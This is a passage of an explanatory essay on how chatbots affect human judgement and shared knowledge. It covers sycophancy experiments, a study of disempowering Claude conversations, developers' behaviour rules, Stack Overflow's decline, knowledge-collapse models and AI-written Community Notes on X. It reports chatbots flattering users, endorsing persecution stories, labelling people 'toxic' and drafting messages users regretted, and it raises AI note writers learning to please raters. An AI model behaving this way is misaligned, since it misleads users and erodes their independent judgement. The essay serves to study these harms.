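Repairing the quarrel meant things like apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because the chatbot had much less information about them than the participants did. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after an approving reply from the chatbot, compared with 75% after a critical one.

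Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the approving adviser more and, in the live chat, were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Neither a warm tone nor an AI label changed how they judged the quarrel, although they trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI. Telling people that the adviser is a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from its flattery. Participants often described approving chatbots as "objective" or "fair", which is the mistake in the Bayesian example. Those who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected.

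These experiments do not show how much harm flattery does compared with asking nobody. They had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The numbers in the table therefore measure the difference between being told "you were right" and being told "you were wrong". A candid friend's verdict would also influence people, and it should. In the live chats, the critical chatbot disapproved of the user's behaviour no matter who was at fault, so some of the participants who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions right after a single conversation. The experiments do establish that people tend to follow a chatbot's verdict on their own behaviour and prefer a favourable one.

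Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, and they suggest that regulators could require tests for it before release. The GPT-4o episode only partly supports their conclusion. OpenAI released a flattering model because users liked it, but withdrew it within days when the flattery became embarrassing. Companies have a reason to avoid flattery that users notice, but much less reason to avoid flattery that users mistake for good advice.

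### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find out how often chatbots lead people astray in ordinary use. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic. The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not match her values.

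Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when that isn't her view. Or it might draft a public comment for her that fails to express her position. Deferring to someone else does not count in itself, and losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or live by her values.

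Sharma and colleagues could seldom see what users believed beforehand or did afterwards, so they mostly rated each conversation's *potential* to disempower. The most common severe problem, a distorted picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, Claude endorsed users' elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it called people the user knew "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote out romantic messages in full and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users, including one who commented "it wasn't me", later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

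One in a thousand is rare for any one user, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have up to 100,000 such cases daily. The figure also counts only severe cases, so it probably excludes those in which a chatbot wrongly assures someone that she owes her sister no apology, which Cheng's results suggest are common.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had added this kind of rating to GPT-4o's training, so the finding supports OpenAI's explanation with data from another company's chatbot. The evidence is not conclusive, because few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Problematic conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but this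 may also reflect a change in who gave ratings.

Leaving out thumbs ratings might not solve the problem. Developers often train a *preference model*, a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On prompts written for the test, it still sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

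### When the belief comes from the chatbot

Sycophancy returns a user's own view to her with added confidence. A chatbot can also supply a view that she did not have. A user who arrives with a complaint about her boyfriend and leaves convinced that he is a narcissist has received both. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* calls it *belief offloading* when people leave the forming or upkeep of their beliefs to an AI, and sets three conditions:

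- **Uptake:** the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote.
- **Formation:** she reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration:** the belief lasts, and keeps guiding her in other situations.

In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it recommends Waitrose, an expensive British supermarket. He keeps shopping there, others come to see him as posh, and eventually he sees himself that way. Without the chatbot, he might have chosen the discount chain ALDI and different friends. The story is a little far-fetched, but it shows how a belief can develop from a question that did not seem to be about beliefs.

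The third condition separates belief offloading from following a piece of advice once, and it is the hardest to test. Cheng and colleagues questioned people immediately after the conversation, and Sharma and colleagues could read only single conversations. A study would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether a chatbot's verdict on a boyfriend still shapes someone's life a year later. The paper on belief offloading offers a definition and a theory but doesn't measure how often it happens.

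Most people who use chatbots use one of a few models, so an update to one of them could push millions of people's beliefs in the same direction. Sycophancy would instead tend to harden whatever views people already hold. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues treat both as threats to democracy in a working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*. They point out that the hardening happens in private. When a politician flatters a crowd, opponents can answer, but nobody else reads what a chatbot tells one user about immigration.

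### The developers' own rules

Developers have written rules against much of this. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the spec around five values, two of which directly concern users' independence of mind. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

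OpenAI's Model Spec rejects two approaches, in passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in cases they did not foresee, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may mention that she could regret it, but it should not treat its guess about her later feelings as her decision. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Someone who once mentioned being a committed Democrat should therefore still get a balanced account of a Supreme Court ruling.

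In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and not to flatter people or cultivate their reliance for its own sake. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who needs code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve should get help that teaches her. Claude can give emotional support to a person who seeks it while encouraging her to find other support too.

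Mowshowitz thinks the documents differ mainly in form, since OpenAI sets out principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. They also use reflection differently. Anthropic wants Claude to consider which kinds of reliance a person would endorse if she thought about it, which requires a guess. OpenAI also allows its models to guess, but stresses that they should use the guess to help her think and then accept her decision. The two approaches should produce the same reply in most conversations, but their replies could differ for a student who keeps asking for finished essays and has never said whether she wants to learn to write.

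Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The Democrat example supports this, because few people would think that stating one's party is a request for slanted news. A more useful example would show how the model should answer a grieving son who asks whether he visited his mother often enough.

A developer's rule against sycophancy does not guarantee that its models will follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, and *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' published rules, cites that update as an example of the significant gaps that remain between rules and behaviour. Cheng's comparison of eleven models is another test, and every developer's models did badly on it, though those models are now old. OpenAI concedes that its current models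 do not fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec, as Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports, and says it is exploring training methods that would help them learn its principles.

### Protecting people who have not asked for it

One objection to rules against dependence is that they are paternalistic. Adults are entitled to seek comfort, have someone else write their messages and take advice without being taught to think for themselves. People already rely on friends, priests and secretaries for these things. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings they found may reflect a robust wish to defer. They add that an AI also risks disempowering a user if it replaces her values with its own, even when this is well meant. A chatbot would be doing this if it refused to write a user's love letter on the grounds that she should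 find her own words.

The objection is a strong reason not to withhold help, but a weak reason not to withhold flattery. If a chatbot tells a user that her business plan has no customers, she can still open the shop. She also hasn't chosen flattery if she believes she is getting an independent opinion, as many of Cheng's participants apparently did. Someone who asks for a pep talk before a job interview knows what she is getting, so a chatbot can give her one without deceiving her. OpenAI's rule that a model may take a side on request but not on a hunch is about right.

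Dependence is harder to deal with because honesty alone does not prevent it. A user may get honest advice from a chatbot on every message she sends her boyfriend and eventually no longer write any without it. If she is content with this, stopping her would be paternalistic. But if she has asked for limits, as a student might ask a chatbot to give hints but never answers, holding her to them respects her own decision.

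OpenAI's Model Spec gives users only a weak way to bind themselves, because a later instruction from the user overrides an earlier one. Mowshowitz discusses a user who has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she just asks for a lava cake, the model reminds her of the rule, but if she says she wants it despite the rule, the model orders it. He thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that, at least by making the rule a nuisance to undo. A firmer rule would help the student at midnight before a deadline, when she is most likely to want the answers. It would also frustrate someone who had changed her mind for good reasons, and the chatbot would have to guess which situation it was dealing with.

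## Stack Overflow and the supply of shared knowledge

Relying on a chatbot can also affect people outside the conversation. When a programmer asks ChatGPT why her code crashes, nobody else sees the answer. Before ChatGPT, she might have asked on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers have answered one another's questions since 2008. Anyone with the same problem could then find the answer, and AI companies could train their models on it.

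### A site that ran out of questions

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts are approximate. For July 2026, KIberblick found 1,175 questions, while PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* found 1,442. The database omits deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall in questions is probably steeper.

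Stack Overflow was declining long before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start to around 2014, and Techzine reports that many users blame hostile moderators. But if the number of questions had kept falling at its average rate from 2014 to 2022, programmers would still have asked about 80,000 in September 2026. Hostile moderation can't explain why the decline sped up so suddenly, though it may explain why people left so readily once they had an alternative.

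del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, separated ChatGPT's effect from other causes by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The others were for university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was still bad at. The researchers fitted this equation to weekly posts (questions and answers) from January 2022 to May 2023:

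log(posts) = site's usual level + effect of the week + β × *D* + error

*D* is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far Stack Overflow departed from the other sites. The estimate of β is −0.163, an average fall of 15%, and the gap had grown to about 25% by the end of April 2023. This is probably an underestimate, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and some mathematicians surely tried ChatGPT too. For questions alone, the average fall was 10%, and the evidence for it was weaker.

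The comparison doesn't work for later years, because models became good at mathematics and became available in Russia and China. There is therefore no control group for most of the collapse, and the main evidence about those years is which questions disappeared.

### Which questions disappeared

The loss matters because ChatGPT seems to have replaced good questions as well as bad ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that posts received from other users. Posts by first-time users fell least, by 8% relative to the comparison sites, compared with about 22% for people with between one and 100 earlier posts and 15% for people with more than 100.

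These results cover only six months. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the site until November 2025 and had a language model grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The basic questions that people stopped asking were mostly about popular topics, on which models had plenty of training data. Han and colleagues found no such shift in topics between 2019 and 2022, which supports the idea that AI caused the change.

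They conclude that more complex knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If Python is typical, programmers asked roughly 16,000 advanced questions a month when ChatGPT appeared and 2,200 at the end of 2025, so most of the hard questions had gone too. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports research that also found that quality declined and many experts left.

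### What a public answer is worth to others

Suppose a programmer spends an hour solving a problem that 30 other people will run into. Writing up the solution would take her 15 minutes and might save them 30 hours in total, but she would gain almost nothing from it. Economists call such an effect on other people an *externality*, and people tend to do too little of what mainly benefits others. Stack Overflow reduced this problem because people who wanted help had to ask in public, so they helped later readers without having to be generous. People who can ask a chatbot no longer have that reason to ask in public.

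Other people lose nothing if a chatbot can solve the problem for them just as well, as it probably can for most basic questions. They do lose when someone works out the answer to a new problem that models can't yet solve, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and the answer stays in her chat history. KIberblick adds that readers of a public answer could comment that it no longer worked in a newer version of the software. The AI company may still learn from her conversation, but its competitors can't, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that this will entrench the leading companies.

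Stack Overflow's head of community replied that people predicting the site's demise mistake a change in how people access knowledge for a loss of knowledge, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The site's 60 million questions and answers still exist, but they can't cover software written after they were posted.

Programmers may also be sharing knowledge elsewhere, a possibility that *Coding Alone?* leaves open. The study examined GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, and found that a person's output had become less closely tied to their participation in public discussion.

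There is less evidence about Wikipedia. Han and colleagues cite research in which growth in views and edits stagnated, especially for content that AI could readily supply. This effect is much milder than the collapse of Stack Overflow. One likely reason is that Wikipedia's editors volunteer to write articles, whereas most people who posted questions on Stack Overflow wanted help, which a chatbot can provide. But editors start out as readers, so losing readers could reduce editing later. The same worry arose earlier, when search engines showed facts from Wikipedia on their own results pages.

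### A model of knowledge collapse

Economists have modeled where this could lead. In an early model by Andrew Peterson (2024), people choose between the full range of sources and cheaper AI answers that cluster around common views, so rare knowledge could drop out of use. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) focuses on people's incentive to learn.

In their model, each person has to get two things right. One is general and the same for everybody, such as how a disease works. The other is particular to her case, such as what is wrong with this patient. When she makes an effort to learn, she finds out about her own case and, as a by-product, adds a little to the general knowledge that later generations share. AI tells her only about her own case. In slightly simplified notation:

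knowledge of her own case: *Y* = *p* + *qe* + *τ*

her payoff: *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − *e^α*/*α*

general knowledge in the next generation: *X*′ = 1 / (*d* + 1/(*X* + *kNe*))

*X* is the stock of general knowledge, *e* is her effort and *τ* is the AI's accuracy. *G* turns knowledge into the probability of being right, and rises more and more slowly as knowledge grows. *p* is what she knows about her case without effort, *q* and *k* are how much effort adds to each kind of knowledge, *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and *d* is how fast general knowledge goes out of date. The exponent *α* determines how steeply the burden of effort rises. In this version of the payoff, success requires both parts to be right, though the model also allows general knowledge to have some value alone.

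A more accurate AI raises *Y*, so further effort improves her chances less. She then learns less, and general knowledge shrinks. Because the payoff multiplies the two probabilities, the loss of general knowledge also makes knowing about her own case less valuable, so the next generation makes even less effort. Each person is acting sensibly, because she is better off using the AI and her own contribution to general knowledge is too small to notice.

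Whether the decline ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, *ε* = 1/(*α* − 1), which is the percentage by which effort falls when the return to it falls by 1%. When *X* is close to zero, *G*(*X*) is proportional to the square root of *X*, so effort is proportional to *X* to the power *ε*/2. Keeping the stock constant takes effort proportional to *X*². If *ε* is above 4, effort falls faster than the amount needed to maintain the stock as *X* shrinks, so a small stock dwindles to nothing. A large stock can sustain itself until the AI's accuracy passes a critical level, after which every society in the model ends up with no general knowledge. If *ε* is below 4, more accurate AI still erodes general knowledge but does not eliminate it.

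The table applies these equations to an invented case with *p* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, in which effort is small but many people pool the results. It shows how often people are right in the long run.

| AI accuracy (*τ*) | Own case right | General part right, *ε* = 2 | Both right, *ε* = 2 | General part right, *ε* = 5 | Both right, *ε* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 68% | 97% | 67% | 97% | 67% |
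| 0.2 | 73% | 96% | 70% | 93% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 95% | 72% | 77% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 94% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 84% | 88% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 92% | 68% | 63% | 0% | 0% |

With an elasticity of 2, people do best with a moderately accurate AI, and a very accurate one leaves them worse off than having no AI. With an elasticity of 5, a small improvement in the AI destroys general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider having regulators make AI advice less accurate. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this politically infeasible. It would be hard to tell a patient that her diagnosis was made less accurate for the sake of future medicine. They prefer better ways of pooling what people learn, which always help in the model.

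### The assumptions behind the collapse

An elasticity above 4 is extreme, because halving the return to effort would then cut effort to less than a sixteenth of its previous level. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the real value. It probably differs between fields, since doctors, for example, have to study for years whether or not an AI could diagnose their patients. The 99% fall in questions on Stack Overflow doesn't show that the elasticity is high, because programmers can stop posting and still keep learning.

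The basic model also assumes that AI supplies no general knowledge. This fits Stack Overflow poorly, since the questions that disappeared fastest were basic ones about popular topics, where chatbots evidently do supply general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption by letting AI help people pool their knowledge. In this version, general knowledge still declines as AI improves, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort.

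Total collapse also requires that information about one's own case be worthless without general knowledge. That is roughly true of a blood test that nobody can interpret, but much less true of an AI that tells a patient which pill to take. Finally, the people in each generation are identical in the model. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real generations overlap and that people's preferences differ. Some people would go on studying diseases or programming languages out of curiosity, even if it had no practical benefit.

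A constant supply of knowledge from such people would make a large difference. Suppose that in the invented case, with an elasticity of 5 and an AI accuracy of 0.5, enthusiasts keep producing a fiftieth as much general knowledge as everyone together did before AI. People would then get the general part right 78% of the time instead of never. They would get both parts right 61% of the time, still below the 67% they managed without AI. The model's prediction of decline is therefore much more robust than its prediction of collapse.

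### Models that learn from models

*Model collapse* is a different process, in which AI models get worse because they are trained on text that earlier models wrote. Kallel and El Louadi cite experiments by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in which models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lost the rare cases in the original data. This process is statistical and does not depend on anyone's incentives.

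For example, suppose a model estimates the average and spread of people's heights from 100 measurements and then generates 100 artificial heights. The next model learns from those heights, and so on. The variance within a sample of 100 is on average 1% smaller than the variance of its source, so after 100 generations the average variance has fallen to 37% of the original, and very tall and very short people have almost vanished from the data.

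Suppose that ten of the 100 heights in each generation are fresh measurements of real people. By the same arithmetic, the variance settles at about 95% of its original value, because the new data restore the variance that copying loses. The prediction of model collapse therefore applies to models that learn only from other models, and developers can avoid it if they have enough fresh human data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fear a shortage of such data if people stop writing in public. So far, models have become much better at programming while Stack Overflow has emptied, so the shortage has not stopped progress.

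People and models can also mislead each other when human text is plentiful, because much of it now repeats what a chatbot told the writer. Yang and colleagues warn about this kind of feedback loop. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from what people believe and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Separate AIs trained on particular topics or communities reliably help, and replacing them with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

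### Whether AI can replace what people no longer share

Optimists reply that AI can produce general knowledge itself. This is most convincing where a machine can check the result, for example by verifying a mathematical proof or running code. Acemoglu and colleagues add such a source to their model, and it has the same effect as the enthusiasts. General knowledge no longer falls to zero, although better advice about people's own cases still reduces it. Where nobody can easily check the results, they expect AI-written material to become self-referential. An AI that has just fixed a bug could also publish the solution with almost no extra effort, which would remove much of the externality if its users allowed this and somebody checked the solution.

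People may also put the effort that AI saves them into harder problems and publish what they find. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the crucial test, because the collapse model's mechanism would fail if people did so systematically. Productivity studies can't test this, since they measure how much faster people work, not what they add to public knowledge. Counting questions on Stack Overflow can't test it either, because knowledge may have moved to private chats and company wikis.

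A better test would compare problems in software released since programmers stopped asking in public with equally common problems from before ChatGPT. Researchers could measure how long a correct solution took to appear anywhere in public, including in documentation and posts written by AI, and whether current models solve the new problems as often as the old ones. If solutions appear as quickly as before and models do just as well, the decline of Stack Overflow has done little harm. If solutions stay private and models do worse on newer software, the shared stock of knowledge is shrinking. To measure the elasticity, researchers could give randomly chosen teams assistants of different accuracy and record how much the teams learn and publish.

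Good results in programming would not guarantee good results in medicine or law, because an AI can quickly test code by running it but has no similarly quick way to test a treatment or a legal argument.

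## AI-written fact-checks on X

Programmers left Stack Overflow to ask their questions in private chats, but on the social network X, formerly Twitter, AI contributes to a public project. Volunteers there write Community Notes, short corrections that cite a source and appear beneath misleading posts. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, but volunteers still rate the notes to decide which ones everyone else sees. To be shown, a note must satisfy people who usually disagree with one another, which is harder than pleasing a single user.

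### How a note reaches readers

Twitter started the project in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors propose notes on any post they like, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, a note appeared if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". That rule favours whichever political side has more raters, and an organised group can exploit it. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

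predicted rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

Here *μ* is the overall average, *iᵤ* is how generous rater *u* is, and *iₙ* is how helpful note *n* is compared with other notes. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, so it is positive when both lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm estimates these viewpoints from the ratings, without data on raters' politics, and gives similar numbers to people who tend to agree about notes. Only *iₙ* determines a note's status. In the 2022 version, a note appears if *iₙ* is at least 0.40 and fails if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

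Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and Dan is on the right, with a viewpoint of +1. If the overall average is 0.5 and all four are equally generous, the best-fitting note term is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.5.

| Note | Ann (left) | Bob (left) | Cat (left) | Dan (right) | Share "helpful" | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% | 0.00 |
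| B | yes | yes | no | yes | 75% | 0.33 |
| C | yes | no | no | yes | 50% | 0.17 |
| D | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 0.50 |

A clear majority supports note A, but the raters' viewpoints explain all four ratings, so its note term is zero. Note C has fewer supporters but scores higher because Dan is one of them. Only note D would appear.

Real notes need at least five ratings, and the algorithm has to estimate everyone's viewpoint and generosity at the same time. It also penalises large values, five times as heavily for the note term as for the viewpoints. The algorithm therefore attributes a note's popularity to shared politics wherever that could explain it.

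In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. A larger survey in April 2022 found a reduction of 26%, but it tested only the new model and included some notes that scored too low to appear on Twitter. Twitter also randomly assigned some users to see notes on the site itself, and they were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts with notes. All the researchers worked for Twitter, but journalists' fact-checks have effects of similar size.

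The system's main weakness is that few notes appear, and those that do appear late. The Decoder article *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites a study in which 8.3% of the notes proposed on X appeared, after an average of 26 hours. By then, most people who will ever see a misleading post have seen it.

### From a request to a note

AI can write more notes and write them sooner. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X uses AI for this. Miller, Baxter and their colleagues work for SpaceXAI, the company that runs X and makes the chatbot Grok. Anyone can connect an AI writer to Community Notes through a public interface, but the company's own system, the Community Writer, is by far the largest.

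X's users start the process by pressing a button to request a note on a post, or by replying to the post to ask Grok whether it is true. A classifier then estimates which of these posts are likely to end up with an approved note, and drops many of the others. Two versions of Grok search the web and X for evidence, and each can draft up to three notes or decline to write one. One version has had extra training on what raters found helpful in the past.

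Several filters then discard weak drafts. One predicts whether raters will approve the note. Another compares it with 100 recent successful notes and 100 recent failed ones, and a third checks screenshots of the cited sources against the images in the post. Once a note is up for rating, another model checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

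In June 2026, the largest feed of requests contained 682,889 posts over four weeks. The classifier kept about 117,000 of them, and Grok drafted notes for 77,000. Notes for 9,000 posts passed the filters, and human raters approved notes for 946. Human raters have the final say on every note that appears, but software discards most of the possible notes before any human sees them.

In those four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed. Its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes failing notes early. Of the posts with a shown note, 42% had only AI notes, 30% had only human ones and the rest had both.

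Miller and colleagues conclude that AI adds to human work, and that volunteers who saw an AI note on those 42% of posts felt no need to write another. Some of them might have written a note if the AI had not done so first, but the totals suggest that this loss of human notes is small. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, then for every 100 notes shown before AI writers arrived, it added about 97, while everyone else's output fell from 100 to about 89.

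But comparisons with 2025 may make the results look better than they are, because volunteers had already become less active. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok began answering questions on X. A fall in ratings would be the most serious loss, because the system still depends on people to rate notes, even when AI writes them.

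### A field test by outsiders

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) describe an independent test of an AI note writer they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It used a version of Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and X labelled these notes as AI-written. Volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The study compares the two sets of notes using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

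On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, which averaged about 0.79. The advantage was about as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. A note needs support from both sides, so the higher ratings from the centre and left help AI notes less than their size suggests.

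Yet only 13% of the AI notes appeared on X, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. A volunteer could write a note as soon as she saw a misleading post, while an AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On the 814 posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones. Later notes have less time to collect ratings, and the median AI note received 22, compared with 51 for the median human note.

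A note with fewer ratings gets a lower score even if the ratings are just as good. The algorithm's penalty pulls every note's term towards zero with the same strength, and more ratings counteract it more. Suppose a note's ratings alone would give it a term of 0.45, and the penalty has the same effect as adding three ratings typical of a perfectly average note (a strength invented for this example). With 51 ratings, the term is 0.45 × 51/54, or 0.425, and the note appears. With 22 ratings, it is 0.45 × 22/25, or 0.396, and the note stays hidden.

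To remove this effect, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Slightly more AI notes passed the threshold (2.4% against 1.9%), but that difference could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally 71% of the time, the AI note higher 16% of the time, and the human note higher 13% of the time. Raters therefore judged the AI notes to be at least as good as the human notes, though not dramatically better.

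The Community Writer's later results fit the timing explanation. It has access to larger feeds, where some posts arrive within minutes. When both it and another writer proposed notes on a post, its note was first 60% of the time. In June, its notes were also more likely to appear than those of other writers. But it is a different system, so better writing may account for some of this.

Raters praised notes by Li and Bakker's AI writer more often than human notes for good sources, and complained less often of bias or speculation. The AI notes cited the news agency Reuters more often (8% against 2%). Volunteers most often cited X itself, in 19% of their notes, and a few notes cited Grok. But critical raters marked 37% of AI notes as unnecessary, compared with 26% of human ones, often because the AI had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim.

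### Approval and accuracy

None of these results shows that the notes are true. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and neither Miller and colleagues nor Li and Bakker had experts check the facts. In Li and Bakker's test, critical raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24% and 23%), which is mildly reassuring, but raters can miss errors too. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that study predates AI writers and covers a subject with unusually good sources.

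Requiring approval from both sides should keep out many false notes, because people are quick to spot mistakes that hurt their own side. It does much less to stop mistakes that both sides find plausible, and it also keeps out many true notes. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the posts it examined that made false claims about the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes in simulations.

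AI writers can't easily solve this problem by writing more notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, by the builder of an independent AI writer, describes a false story that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. People and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts about it, but only about 2% had passed when the builder checked.

An AI writer trained on ratings may also learn to please the raters. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows that training on approval can produce flattery. Community Notes has some protection against this, since a note that flatters one side will annoy the other. The greater danger is that the AI learns to avoid subjects where the truth is unpopular.

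X's rules encourage AI writers to choose easier subjects. X sets each writer's daily limit by its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that pass minus the share that raters reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500, so a writer that doubles its rate from 10% to 20% by choosing easier subjects can go from about five net successes a day to about 100. The builder of the election bot had it write about health as well to improve its numbers. Its notes on innocuous questions such as the causes of body odour did well, but raters reacted badly to notes explaining that COVID vaccines are safe.

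The Community Writer's filters could make the problem worse. If they discard a true but unwelcome note because they predict that it will fail, raters never get to prove the prediction wrong, and later models can't learn from the note's success. Independent fact-checkers could measure how often this happens by grading a random sample of all drafts, including those the filters discarded. If the discarded drafts were mostly wrong or trivial, the filters would be saving volunteers' time while losing few useful notes.

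Another objection is that one company runs the platform, the chatbot and the largest note writer. SpaceXAI has partly answered this. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and has the same limits, and its code and prompts are public. Outsiders can also download the ratings and rerun the scoring, so they would probably notice if the company pushed through a note that volunteers had rejected.

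It would be easier to influence which notes the AI writes. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, has said he has worked to make Grok "less woke". NewsGuard found that he had posted at least four of the false midterm claims, none of which carried a note. The missing notes aren't evidence of interference, since partisan posts rarely get notes anyway. But reading the code and prompts can't reveal everything a model has learned to leave alone in training. Outsiders could look for bias by comparing the requests the Community Writer declines with those other writers accept.

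Competition is a partial safeguard, but only 19 of the AI accounts that had published notes were still active in June 2026. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* raises the concern that a handful of operators now decide which languages and topics receive attention. If enough volunteers remain, they can still write about anything the bots don't cover.

### Asking Grok directly

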